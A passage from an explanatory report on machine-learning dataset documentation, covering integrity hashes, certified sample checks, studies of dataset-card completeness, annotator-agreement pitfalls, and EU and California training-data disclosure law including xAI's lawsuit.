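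A matching hash shows that a user has the file that somebody described, but not that the description is true or the data are sound, because a table with errors has a hash too. It also offers little protection if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash published beside it, so users need to get the hash from a separate source, such as the paper that introduced the dataset.

Some datasets keep changing. For a table of share prices that grows every day, MLCommons recommends hashes for the files of past years but not for the current year's file. A researcher who uses the current file should save a copy or record a cut-off date so that others can reconstruct her data.

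### Certificates instead of descriptions

Besides hashes, which show whether a dataset has changed, machine-readable records could include measures of its quality. SIEVE, the plan for checking random samples from datasets of program code, would publish its results on a "Confidence Card". The card would list the exact version of the dataset, the property being checked, the program that checks it, the number of rows checked, the number that failed, and a range for the true failure rate.

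Mbodji and colleagues based the plan partly on interviews with 18 people who work with code datasets. The interviewees rarely found licensing problems by checking for them, and more often heard of them from colleagues, talks or reviewers. Teams often gave up on a bad dataset without telling anyone, so others could waste time on the same one.

Under the plan, a sponsor chooses the properties and the highest acceptable failure rates. A public random number determines which rows to check, so the sponsor cannot pick the good ones. Users of the dataset run the checks, and arbiters repeat them before they update the card.

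The top of the range is the smallest failure rate *u* above the observed rate *p* for which

*t* × *d*(*p*, *u*) ≥ log(2 log₂(2*t*) ÷ *δ*)

where

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a* ÷ *b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*))

Here *t* is the number of rows checked, and *δ* is the accepted risk that the range will ever miss the true rate, usually 5%. The function *d* measures how badly a true rate of *u* would fit the observed results. The right-hand side grows slowly with *t*, which keeps the guarantee valid even if people look at the card after every row.

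The paper's sample card sets a limit of 0.5% on the share of programs that fail to build. Of 2,500 programs, 7 failed, or 0.28%. The card gives a range of 0.13% to 0.48% and lists the dataset as clean. But the formula puts the top of the range at about 0.83%, so the verdict should be "pending". If programs continued to fail at the same rate, the dataset would pass after about 11,000 checks. An advantage of such cards is that anyone can redo the calculation from the published counts and find errors like this one, which would be impossible with a claim that "most programs build".

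The guarantee assumes that the check always gives the same result for the same row. This is difficult to ensure for code, because a program that builds today may fail next year when a library it needs disappears. The guarantee also covers only properties that someone can test row by row. A card could certify that 99% of the hospital's stays have a plausible creatinine value, even if the analyst had made the table more likely to pass by deleting the high values.

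### Documentation drafted by language models

Language models can write the prose sections that other tools leave blank. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) generated cards for 48 models on Hugging Face from the files in their repositories. It assessed whether the cards were factually correct and how much the results depended on the files provided, and concluded that the method has potential. It also used a language model to rearrange existing cards into a standard template, and checked the results for lost information and invented statements.

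*AutoDDG* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generated descriptions of tables and found that they made the tables significantly easier to find with a search engine. It also assessed whether the descriptions were faithful to the data. *Less Is More?* (2026) gave language models progressively richer information about datasets and reported that the extra context can make descriptions worse.

A description can match the table and still mislead. A language model given only the hospital's finished rows cannot detect that kidney patients are missing. If it is also given the script, it will find the line that deletes values above 600, and may write that the team "removed implausible measurements", which sounds like a medical judgement even though the analyst never asked a doctor. Leaving the entry blank would be better, because readers would then at least know to ask.

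Al Attrach and colleagues raise other objections to leaving the whole record to a language model. The output can differ from one run to the next, large hospital databases do not fit into a model's input, and some medical file formats need special programs to read them. An AI agent can run such programs, which deals with the last objection, but it would have to ask the analyst for the reasons behind a step.

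### Releasing the whole pipeline

The strongest record is the pipeline itself: the source data, the code with its settings and software versions, and the intermediate tables. With these, anyone can rerun the steps, compare the results with the published files, and change one choice to see what difference it makes. The code also serves as the description of the steps, so the two cannot diverge. In the reproduction study of 22 AI papers, shared code often made up for gaps in the text.

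Dolma 3 is a recent, very large example. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released this corpus in November 2025 with its Olmo 3 language models. It published the programs for cleaning the text, removing duplicates and taking out benchmark questions. It also published both a large pool of text and the smaller selection it trained the models on, so outsiders can compare the two to see what the selection left out. For C4, Dodge and colleagues had to rebuild the corpus to find out what its word list had removed.

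Few outsiders can afford to rerun a pipeline on trillions of words, but the rest can still test it on a small part of the text. Privacy is harder to work around, because it prevents the hospital from publishing its original export. If the hospital published only its script, outsiders could read the steps but not repeat them. It could also publish the number of stays before and after each step, and let approved researchers run the script on the export.

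### Steps without reasons or origins

Even a fully released pipeline covers the data's history only from the point of collection. A web corpus usually starts with a crawl, which records each page's address and download time but not whether the person who wrote the page would have agreed to its use.

A researcher using the stroke table from Kaggle could log every step from the downloaded file to her predictions, but no one could tell from the log whether the patients existed. Her PROV record would still be valid, because a chain can begin with an entity that has no recorded origin. A link to the Kaggle page would also be a valid entry in the NeurIPS field for source datasets.

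A standard format does not make a statement true. An uploader could falsely attribute a table to a hospital in PROV as easily as in a sentence. PROV lets people record who wrote a provenance record, which helps if that person is known and willing to answer questions. Similarly, a code for "general research use" shows what somebody entered, which may differ from what patients agreed to.

Most automatic records also omit the reasons for decisions. Scheurer and colleagues note that cleaning tools such as OpenRefine keep a history of operations but are not organised around the purpose of the research or the justification for each decision. In their own design, a person must approve every change, and the program stores the decision with the evidence. They have built a prototype but not yet tested whether it helps. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026)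 reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation tools and found that even automated tools left individuals with work to do.

Some of that work could be very small. For example, a pipeline could block the deletion of any rows until the analyst types a reason, even one as short as "typing errors".

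## How complete documentation is and whether it changes decisions

Most dataset makers can delete rows without giving a reason, and sites such as Hugging Face let them publish the resulting dataset without a description. Researchers have counted how many people write descriptions and examined what those descriptions contain, but they have done much less to find out whether readers act on them.

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

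Hugging Face displays a dataset's description as a "dataset card", a page of text stored with the files. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined the 24,065 datasets that the site hosted on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty. Only 7,433 datasets, or 30.9%, had any description, but they accounted for 95.0% of all downloads.

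Most datasets had no description, but nearly all downloads were of datasets that had one, and just 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads. These figures do not show that a card attracts users, because famous benchmarks attract users anyway and are more likely to be given cards. Rarely downloaded datasets can still do harm. The stroke and diabetes tables on Kaggle led to 125 published studies, and 125 downloads would hardly show up in a large site's statistics.

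Hugging Face suggests five sections for a card. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) read a random sample of 321 cards from July 2022 to see which of these sections had any content.

| Section of the card | What it covers | Cards with some content |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Summary, tasks, languages | 68% |
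| Dataset structure | Columns, examples, training and test parts | 67% |
| Additional information | Makers, licence, citation | 46% |
| Dataset creation | Sources, reasons, annotation, sensitive information | 17% |
| Considerations for using the data | Social impact, biases, limitations | 9% |

Only 12% of the cards had information about the annotators. At the time, 28.5% of datasets had a card with any text, so only about one dataset in 20 came with any account of how people had made it (0.285 × 0.17 ≈ 0.05).

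Yang and colleagues found that popular datasets had more complete dataset cards. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 had text in all five sections, compared with only 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on considerations made up 2.1% of the words. Most of these cards had some text in that section, so they would score highly on a count of completed sections, however little their makers wrote about biases and limitations.

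In the eight months between the two counts, the share of datasets with a description rose from 28.5% to 30.9%, while the number without one grew from 4,833 to 16,632. The site was doubling in size every 18 weeks, so most of its present datasets were probably added after the second count, and the shares may have changed since.

### What popular datasets leave out

A documentation section that contains text may still lack the facts a user needs. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They recorded whether each page included about 40 specific pieces of information, most of them taken from the datasheet questions. The study first appeared in 2023, so it covers roughly the same period as the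 card counts.

Very few of the 100 datasets had more than half of the information.

| Information | Datasets that provide it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the dataset | 95% |
| Number of examples | 90% |
| Licence or terms of use | 79% |
| How the makers collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned, preprocessed or labelled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
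| Uses that the makers advise against | 2% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information on whether those people had consented. The pages were best at explaining what users could do with the data and worst at explaining how it was collected and processed.

Whether a dataset's documentation covered maintenance depended mostly on the website hosting it. All 25 Hugging Face datasets had information about updates, but none of those on OpenML or at UC Irvine did. The pattern was almost reversed for missing values, which were documented for all 25 datasets on OpenML and 22 of the 25 at UC Irvine, but for only three on Kaggle and none on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues suggest that information tends to be present where the site's format has a place for it, which is probably a better explanation than differences in how careful contributors are.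 A website could therefore improve thousands of descriptions by adding a field.

On Kaggle, 15 of the 25 datasets had a description of how the data were collected, slightly more than on Hugging Face. The study probably missed some documentation, because dataset makers may explain their methods in a paper instead of on the download page. It also measured whether information was present, not whether it was true, so a false statement that the data came from clinics in Bangladesh would have counted as documentation.

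### Research datasets judged by curators' standards

Documentation can be incomplete even for datasets presented at a leading conference. Bhardwaj and colleagues assessed 25 randomly selected datasets published at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023, using 19 criteria, many of them from data curation, the profession of keeping data usable over the long term. Six datasets had no datasheet or similar document. Some makers of the others had altered the standard forms in ways that left out essential details, or had given answers that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

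The criteria are demanding, and a dataset can fail some of them, such as the one on environmental footprint, and still be sound. Others matter directly to trust. Curators call a dataset "authentic" if it is what it purports to be, and its makers should explain how they checked the origin of their data. Anyone who had tried to meet that criterion with the fingerprint images would have discovered that nobody had recorded the blood types.

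Even people who had studied the criteria had difficulty judging documentation. Three reviewers read the same discussion of one dataset's possible harms, and one gave it full marks for ethics, another partial marks, and the third none. Reviewers also misread familiar words. Curators call a dataset reliable if it can stand for the facts it describes, but one reviewer thought the word meant that the dataset would remain available and easy to find.

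Reviewers disagreed on 32% of ratings in the training round and 7% in the last round. Clearer definitions and examples helped, but by the end reviewers were also reading one another's comments and revising their ratings, so reviewers working alone would probably disagree more often. A conference that requires documentation will need to train its reviewers in a similar way if it wants them to judge more than whether a form is complete.

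Specialists who work with recorded speech also find that the documents for different datasets do not cover the same things. Their needs vary, since speech recognition requires many different voices and an artificial voice requires many recordings of one person. For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people in the field and compared the documents for nine voice datasets. They concluded that practitioners could not readily compare the datasets, which makes it harder to choose data that represent speakers fairly.

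### Whether a datasheet changes what readers notice

Complete documentation is useful only if it affects what somebody does. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) identify four ways it could: informing users about risks, helping colleagues work together, prompting ethical reflection, and encouraging better development practices. They analysed 37 proposed forms of documentation for data, models and AI systems, and only eight came with evidence about how they worked in practice.

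Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested experimentally how a datasheet affects its readers. Machine-learning engineers thought aloud while they examined unfamiliar training data for a face-recognition problem. They all saw a description of the problem and a sample of the data, and some also received a datasheet that Boyd had written. The engineers with the datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and they relied on it heavily when trying to understand them.

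This is good evidence that a datasheet can direct readers' attention. Part of the effect is almost inevitable, because a datasheet raises ethical issues by covering subjects such as consent and sensitive groups. That is a legitimate way for a document to work, but the result may not carry over to a vague or incomplete datasheet. Boyd wrote this one for the experiment, and few datasets come with anything as thorough.

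The main findings concern whether engineers notice and understand problems, and the engineers were discussing a hypothetical use of the data. At work, an engineer who notices a problem may have a deadline, no alternative dataset, and a manager who wants the model finished. One of the researchers who built a model from the untraceable Kaggle tables acknowledged that the data's origin was unknown but still made clinical recommendations. Boyd apparently also thought noticing was not enough, and later designed a digital guide to help engineers analyse an ethical concern and find a suitable technical tool.

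Boyd's experiment did not measure whether documentation leads to a more reliable model, and neither did Gundersen and colleagues, who measured whether shared code and data help others repeat a result. A direct test would give the hospital's table to, say, 60 teams and a detailed datasheet to half of them. Each team would build a model to predict avoidable returns, and the researchers would test every model on new patients, including people with kidney failure.

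Both groups would train on the same rows, so the datasheet could help only if its readers acted on it, for example by asking for the original export or warning kidney clinics not to use the model. The researchers would have to record such decisions as well as the models' accuracy, because if the datasheet's only effect was to keep a model out of kidney clinics, the two groups' average accuracy would be the same.

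### What dataset makers find hard to write

Readers also depend on dataset makers knowing what to tell them. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 14 people on four teams at one large technology company. The researchers asked them to answer all 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and after.

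The participants thought documentation was useful. One team had a model built on data whose origin nobody had recorded, and a team member called the data "useless just because there was no documentation on it". The team then designed its own datasheet. Elsewhere, information about datasets was scattered across wikis, emails, slides and newsletters, and people often asked a colleague instead. Several participants considered the code the best documentation, partly because a separate document goes out of date.

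When they tried to answer the questions, the participants had several difficulties:

- They were unsure how much detail to give.
- They struggled to imagine what a person who had never seen the dataset would need to know.
- They usually did not ask anyone for help with a question they could not answer.
- Ten of them had chosen data that arrive continuously, and it was not always clear what counted as the dataset.

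Documenting data for outsiders is harder than it may seem. The hospital team might not explain that ward 12 takes only healthy patients for minor planned operations, because all the staff know it. An outsider could then mistake the ward's low return rate for a sign of excellent care.

The participants also paid more attention to whether they had permission to use a dataset than to whether they should use it and what could go wrong. They did not connect the questions with possible harm to people, although such harm is one of the main reasons for asking them. The hospital team could therefore correctly report that it had deleted 40 stays without realising that the deletion posed a danger to kidney patients. Heger and colleagues recommend explaining how particular features of a dataset can cause harm and what its makers can do about it.

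The study is limited as evidence about datasheets, which Heger and colleagues say they were not evaluating. Participants received every question at once, in a 15-page document, about data that already existed, whereas Gebru and colleagues intended people to adapt the questions and read them before collecting data. Of the 14 participants, 12 had chosen datasets that only their own company used, so they had little reason to write for outsiders.

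### When a description of the whole misleads about a part

A description can also be true of a collection as a whole but wrong about the part a developer needs. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, the August 2026 audit that includes the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, examined resources for training and testing models on harmful content in Hausa, Swahili and French. The auditors rated each language in a collection separately instead of giving the whole collection one rating. They filled in 31 fields for each of the 25 language portions and checked the makers' claims against the paper, the online repository and, where possible, the released files.

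Only six of the 25 portions had a published figure for how well annotators agreed in that language. The lowest was 0.13, on the agreement measure κ (kappa), for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH. Its makers had recruited local fact-checkers as annotators, and they reported and discussed the low figure in their paper. A developer who relies on a general description of the collection instead of reading the whole paper will miss it.

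The formula for κ is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 passages, and each labels 80% of them derogatory, 15% exclusionary and 5% dangerous. If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 66.5% of the passages (0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665). They actually agree on 70.9%, so κ = (0.709 − 0.665) ÷ (1 − 0.665) ≈ 0.13. A datasheet could truthfully report 71% agreement, and few readers would suspect that random labels would agree almost as often.

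An average over several countries can hide such a low κ. If three other countries each had a κ of 0.50, the average of all four would be 0.41. Calculating a single κ from all the passages together can be even more misleading. Suppose two annotators each mark 90 of 100 posts from country A and 10 of 100 posts from country B as hateful, choosing the posts at random.

| Posts | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
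|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Country B | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Both countries together | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |

The combined figure looks respectable, although the labels give no information about which posts in either country are hateful. Chance agreement falls to 50% because each annotator marked half of the 200 posts overall. The annotators exceed that only because both marked far more posts from country A. This is an extreme case, but developers do encounter combined figures. The paper on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of prompts for testing models, gives one overall κ and shows the values for each language only as colours on an unlabelled chart.

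The auditors think the low κ is more likely due to XTREMESPEECH's categories than to careless annotators. The categories were designed for comparing countries and may not have matched distinctions that Kenyan annotators recognise. As support, the auditors point out that agreement was higher in datasets whose categories came from the language community (0.66 and 0.75 for Hausa, for instance).

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because both Hausa figures come from a version of κ that assumes chance would produce every category equally often. In the example with 1,000 passages, this version puts chance agreement at 33.3% instead of 66.5%, which raises κ from 0.13 to 0.56 for the same labels. Documentation therefore has to state which version of κ the makers used and which part of the data it covers.

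The audit found other cases in which a claim about a collection did not hold for one language. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa items, but the online release contains only 300. UbuntuGuard, which covers ten African languages, consists partly of machine-translated policy documents. UbuntuGuard set a minimum translation-quality score of 70 but released both the Swahili documents, which scored 93.30, and the Hausa documents, which scored 66.37. Both languages went through the same procedure, with one native speaker checking 20 samples of each, so an accurate description of the procedure would not have revealed the difference in quality.

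A single auditor rated each portion, and three languages cannot represent all others. Still, anyone can check most of these findings by opening the papers and counting the released files. Dataset makers who have already measured agreement or translation quality can fix the problem fairly easily by reporting the result for each language separately. Some have a good reason not to measure agreement, because it requires several people to read the same abusive text.

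### Why the tools have had little effect

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed publications and found 51 proposals for documentation tools, 31 of which appeared between 2022 and 2024. They identify four problems in how designers think about these tools that could explain why few people use them.

Designers of documentation tools disagree about what documentation is for. Some want makers to reflect on their choices, some want users to be able to examine a dataset quickly, and others want to repair badly organised collections of data. These aims require different tools. A question such as "What could go wrong?" may prompt an analyst to reflect, but it will not help software sort thousands of files. Designers in all three groups usually presented their tools without evidence that the tools achieved the intended effect, so a manager deciding whether to spend a week of staff time on documentation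 has no clear evidence of what the company will gain.

Many tools are also not tailored to the settings where people would use them. For 30 of the 51 tools, the publications did not mention involving users or other affected people in the design. Designers consulted such people for ten tools and built their views into the finished product for only two. More than half of the tools were general frameworks or lists of questions, and users often had to adapt them to a particular hospital, company or legal system.

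The work that documentation requires is another obstacle. One study in the review estimated that an AI FactSheet, a similar document for AI services, takes between six and 24 hours to create. Some of the work is less visible than writing, and employers are less likely to recognise or pay for it. An engineer may need access to personnel records to answer the datasheet question about what data collectors earned, or expertise outside her training to judge whether data could offend or harm people in another culture.

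Most designers of documentation tools left it to others to fit them into existing systems. They expected enthusiastic users to adopt the tools and spread them through their organisations, or they described integration as future work. An analyst who has to leave her usual program and copy figures into a separate form will often put the task off.

This explanation is plausible, and the interviews by Heger and colleagues support parts of it, since their participants wanted documentation built into the software they already used. But Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues studied publications about tools, not organisations that had adopted or rejected them, so they cannot show which of the four problems matters most, or that solving all four would lead more people to write documentation.

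### Support from institutions and reflection by individuals

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that designers should plan for institutions to support documentation instead of treating it as the task of a conscientious individual. Even a conscientious engineer cannot report wages that her employer keeps secret. The comparison of four websites also suggests that institutions can make a large difference, because whether users could find information about missing values depended mainly on where the makers had published the dataset.

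Gebru and colleagues instead want makers to think about their choices while they write the datasheet, which would be useful even if nobody else ever read it. An institution could easily lose this benefit if it tried to help by completing datasheets for them. If the hospital set up an office to fill in datasheets from the log files, the forms would be prompt, consistent and complete, but nobody would have asked the analyst why she deleted the high creatinine values.

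The evidence for this benefit is thin. The Google team that rethought its design decisions while writing a data card is a single case. Participants in the study by Heger and colleagues answered 51 questions without making the connection to possible harm. They did so after the data existed, when less could be changed, so the study does not show that asking earlier would fail. It does suggest that questions alone often do not prompt the reflection their designers hoped for.

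The two positions conflict only if institutional support means that someone else writes the documentation. An employer can set aside time, give access to the necessary records and provide an expert to consult, and still leave the explanation to the person who made the decision. At the hospital, the analyst could get an hour with a kidney specialist before she writes down why she chose a cut-off of 600.

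## What the law and official standards require developers to disclose

Some employers will set aside time for documentation only if the law requires it. The European Union and California now require developers of certain AI products to document their training data. These duties don't extend to people who only publish a dataset, such as whoever uploaded the stroke table to Kaggle. But a company that used the table to build a medical device for the European market would eventually have to explain where the data came from.

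Regulators and business customers can see some of the required documents in confidence. The public ones contain much less information about how developers filtered, cleaned and labelled their data.

| Document | Who can read it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation for high-risk systems | Authorities | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU technical documentation for general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office on request; a shorter version for companies that build on the model | In force, but models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
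| EU summary of training content for general-purpose models | Everyone | The same |
| California's training-data statement for generative AI | Everyone | In force since January 2026 |

### European records for regulators

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats some systems as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or price health insurance, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 10 sets rules for these systems' data, and Annex IV lists what their technical documentation must contain.

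If the insurer used its merged hospital table to price health insurance, it would have to document where the data came from, how it selected them, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what it assumes they measure. For example, it would have to state its assumption that the nurses' labels measure illness, which an official could then question. It would also have to check for bias and identify gaps. Annex IV gives outlier detection as an example of cleaning, so the insurer would have good reason to ask the hospital about high creatinine values.

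Article 10 requires more than documentation, because the data itself must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. This is close to a legal test of fitness for use, so documenting unsuitable data accurately would not satisfy it.

These requirements were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that price insurance. They apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's guide *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The regulation gives delays in technical standards as one reason for the changes.

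The same regulation allows more developers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards to look for bias. This could help them document whether their filters remove more text by some groups than by others. The researchers who audited C4 could only estimate this.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation that includes the origin of the data and methods such as cleaning and filtering. Most developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, but they must still publish a summary.

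The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office can demand documents, test a model, order changes and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. It can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these fail.

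### The European template, field by field

The public summary has to follow a form that the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, but in varying detail:

| Part of the template | What developers have to disclose | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
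| Overall data | Types of content, size in broad ranges, languages, latest collection date | The exact mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and the general approach if they used only part of it | The names of smaller ones |
| Private datasets | Whether they licensed any, and whether these contain text, images, audio or video; names of other private datasets if publicly known | The names of licensed datasets |
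| Web pages they collected | Names and behaviour of their crawlers, dates, types of website, and the largest 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages and the other 90% of domains |
| User data | Whether they used it, and from which services | How they selected it |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it | Models that only cleaned or enriched other data |
| Other sources | A description, for example of data that people labelled for them | Labelling instructions and agreement between annotators |
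| Copyright | How they respected owners' refusals to allow text and data mining | How much data this removed |
| Illegal content | General measures to avoid or remove it | How they selected data to improve the model |

The size ranges are very wide. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), so one model could have 10,000 times as much text as another and still be in the same range. Developers also report the size after preprocessing, so readers can't tell how much of the original text they discarded.

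A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the developer used. If a developer used 5 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset would need more than 150 billion tokens to count as large. The developer could describe a medical collection of 100 billion tokens in general terms without naming it, although a hospital might care about that collection more than any other.

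The part on synthetic data is more useful, because an inspector who suspects subliminal learning needs to know which model produced the data. The template also covers models that give feedback during training, but it excludes models that clean data, even though researchers have shown that the choice of rows alone can give a model a hidden preference.

The largest gap concerns filtering. Developers have to describe how they remove illegal content, but the template expressly excludes "data selection practices" for purposes such as improving a model. A developer who removed every page containing a word on C4's list probably wouldn't have to disclose this, because most of those words are legal. The European Commission excluded selection practices to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

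### The first European summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found four, along with a similar document for Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as an official summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many large developers had released updated models since the summary template appeared. The AI Office could not yet issue fines.

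The researchers scored each document on up to 242 points. The transparency score reflects how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and the usefulness score reflects how easily people can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
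| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The other four developers show that a company can complete most of the form without much trouble.

A developer can score highly without telling readers what is in its data. Bria AI, which trained its model only on licensed data, scored 100% for transparency on private data sources. The template requires little more than ticking boxes for licensed data, and a developer can complete that part without naming any licensed collection. Blankvoort and colleagues measured how well developers had filled in the template and did not compare the answers with the training data.

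They also criticise the template itself for inviting free text, because answers to the same question took different forms and were hard to compare. The summaries were also hard to find because developers put them in different places. One was a PDF on Google Drive, and another was a web page that was hard to save.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, so it would not cover a model that only predicts readmissions or strokes. It covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) notes that it extends to companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. The law contains no penalty of its own, but the state could probably sue under its unfair competition law.

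Developers have to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists them. Those that concern the pipeline most directly are:

- The sources or owners of the datasets
- Whether the developer bought or licensed them
- When the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
- Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
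- Whether the developer used synthetic data

California's law therefore covers cleaning more broadly than the European template does, and it requires developers to state the purpose of the cleaning, though a phrase such as "to improve quality" might be enough. The law requires less disclosure about synthetic data than the template does, because a developer can say that it used synthetic data without naming the model that generated it.

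OpenAI's statement shows how general the answers can be. It lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data as sources, and gives about 2018 as the start of collection. These answers address the topics, but Popular AI reports that they cover OpenAI's systems as a group, so a reader cannot learn whether one model had more medical text than another or whether a particular model used a particular source. The law also requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners" of datasets, and the phrase "public material" does not identify either.

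xAI's statement has similar broad groups, including public internet data and material from third parties. Somebody choosing between ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, would learn very little from the two statements.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores large AI companies on what they disclose about their models. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, compared with 58 in 2024, although some of the criteria had changed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, especially how they acquired it and what it was like. That edition appeared before California's law took effect, so its scores can't be used to judge whether the law has helped.

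### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, summarises its complaint. xAI argues that developers choose their datasets to gain an advantage over rivals, and that the data are valuable "precisely because they are not public". Forcing a company to reveal trade secrets without compensation would, it says, amount to an unconstitutional taking of property. It also argues that the law violates freedom of speech by making the company speak against its will, and that the law is too vague.

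On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law for xAI while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not stated what was unusual about its own datasets or cleaning methods. It had also acknowledged that many companies use overlapping data.

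The argument about speech depends on how strictly a court examines the law. xAI wants the strictest test, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. The judge thought the required disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which product to use. California would then need only a substantial interest and a rule that goes no further than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data, but thought there was too little evidence to decide whether the law goes too far.

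According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win but declined to suspend the law because a suspension required a likelihood of winning.

xAI appealed, and the court heard the case on 18 November. The company argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. In May it had also argued that "consumer curiosity" does not justify the law, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports. California replied that the law requires only general facts about a product, and that xAI had still not identified a secret it would have to reveal. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains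 in force.

xAI's fear about rivals is reasonable if the law requires detail. A list of the websites that a company found most useful could save a competitor months of experiments. The argument is much weaker against a statement as general as the one xAI published the day after it sued, which by its own account revealed no trade secrets. California has the opposite difficulty, because the more it stresses that a general statement is enough, the harder it becomes to argue that consumers can use one to compare products. Confidential records for a regulator would avoid much of this conflict, but then consumers and outside researchers could not read them.

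### Technical standards

Laws such as the AI Act set requirements, and developers can use technical standards to meet them. ISO/IEC 5259, an international standard that defines data quality for a particular context, has five main parts, published in 2024 and 2025. They cover terms, quality measures, management, a process for improving data and the responsibilities of an organisation's leaders. A company can use them to decide what to check and record, but they are voluntary and do not require it to publish anything.

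If the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a standard for the quality and governance of AI datasets. In July 2026, the EU still described preparation of the standards for high-risk AI systems as delayed.

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project to write early "zero drafts" that standards bodies could develop further. One topic is the documentation of datasets and models, and NIST released a nonbinding outline on it for comment that year.

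A standard could require developers to state the cut-off and the number of deleted rows for each cleaning step. Requiring good reasons for these choices would be harder, because no general rule can specify what a good reason is for every dataset.

### What a list of sources leaves out

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a more detailed list of a dataset's contents would not make developers accountable. Such a list does not explain why the data was included, so people cannot challenge the decision to include it. For example, large AI companies run their own web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers select pages. Research on crawlers suggests that this selection can favour older, well-linked websites of English-language institutions. The European template has a field for crawler behaviour, but its examples cover things like paywalls,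 not the order in which crawlers visit pages.

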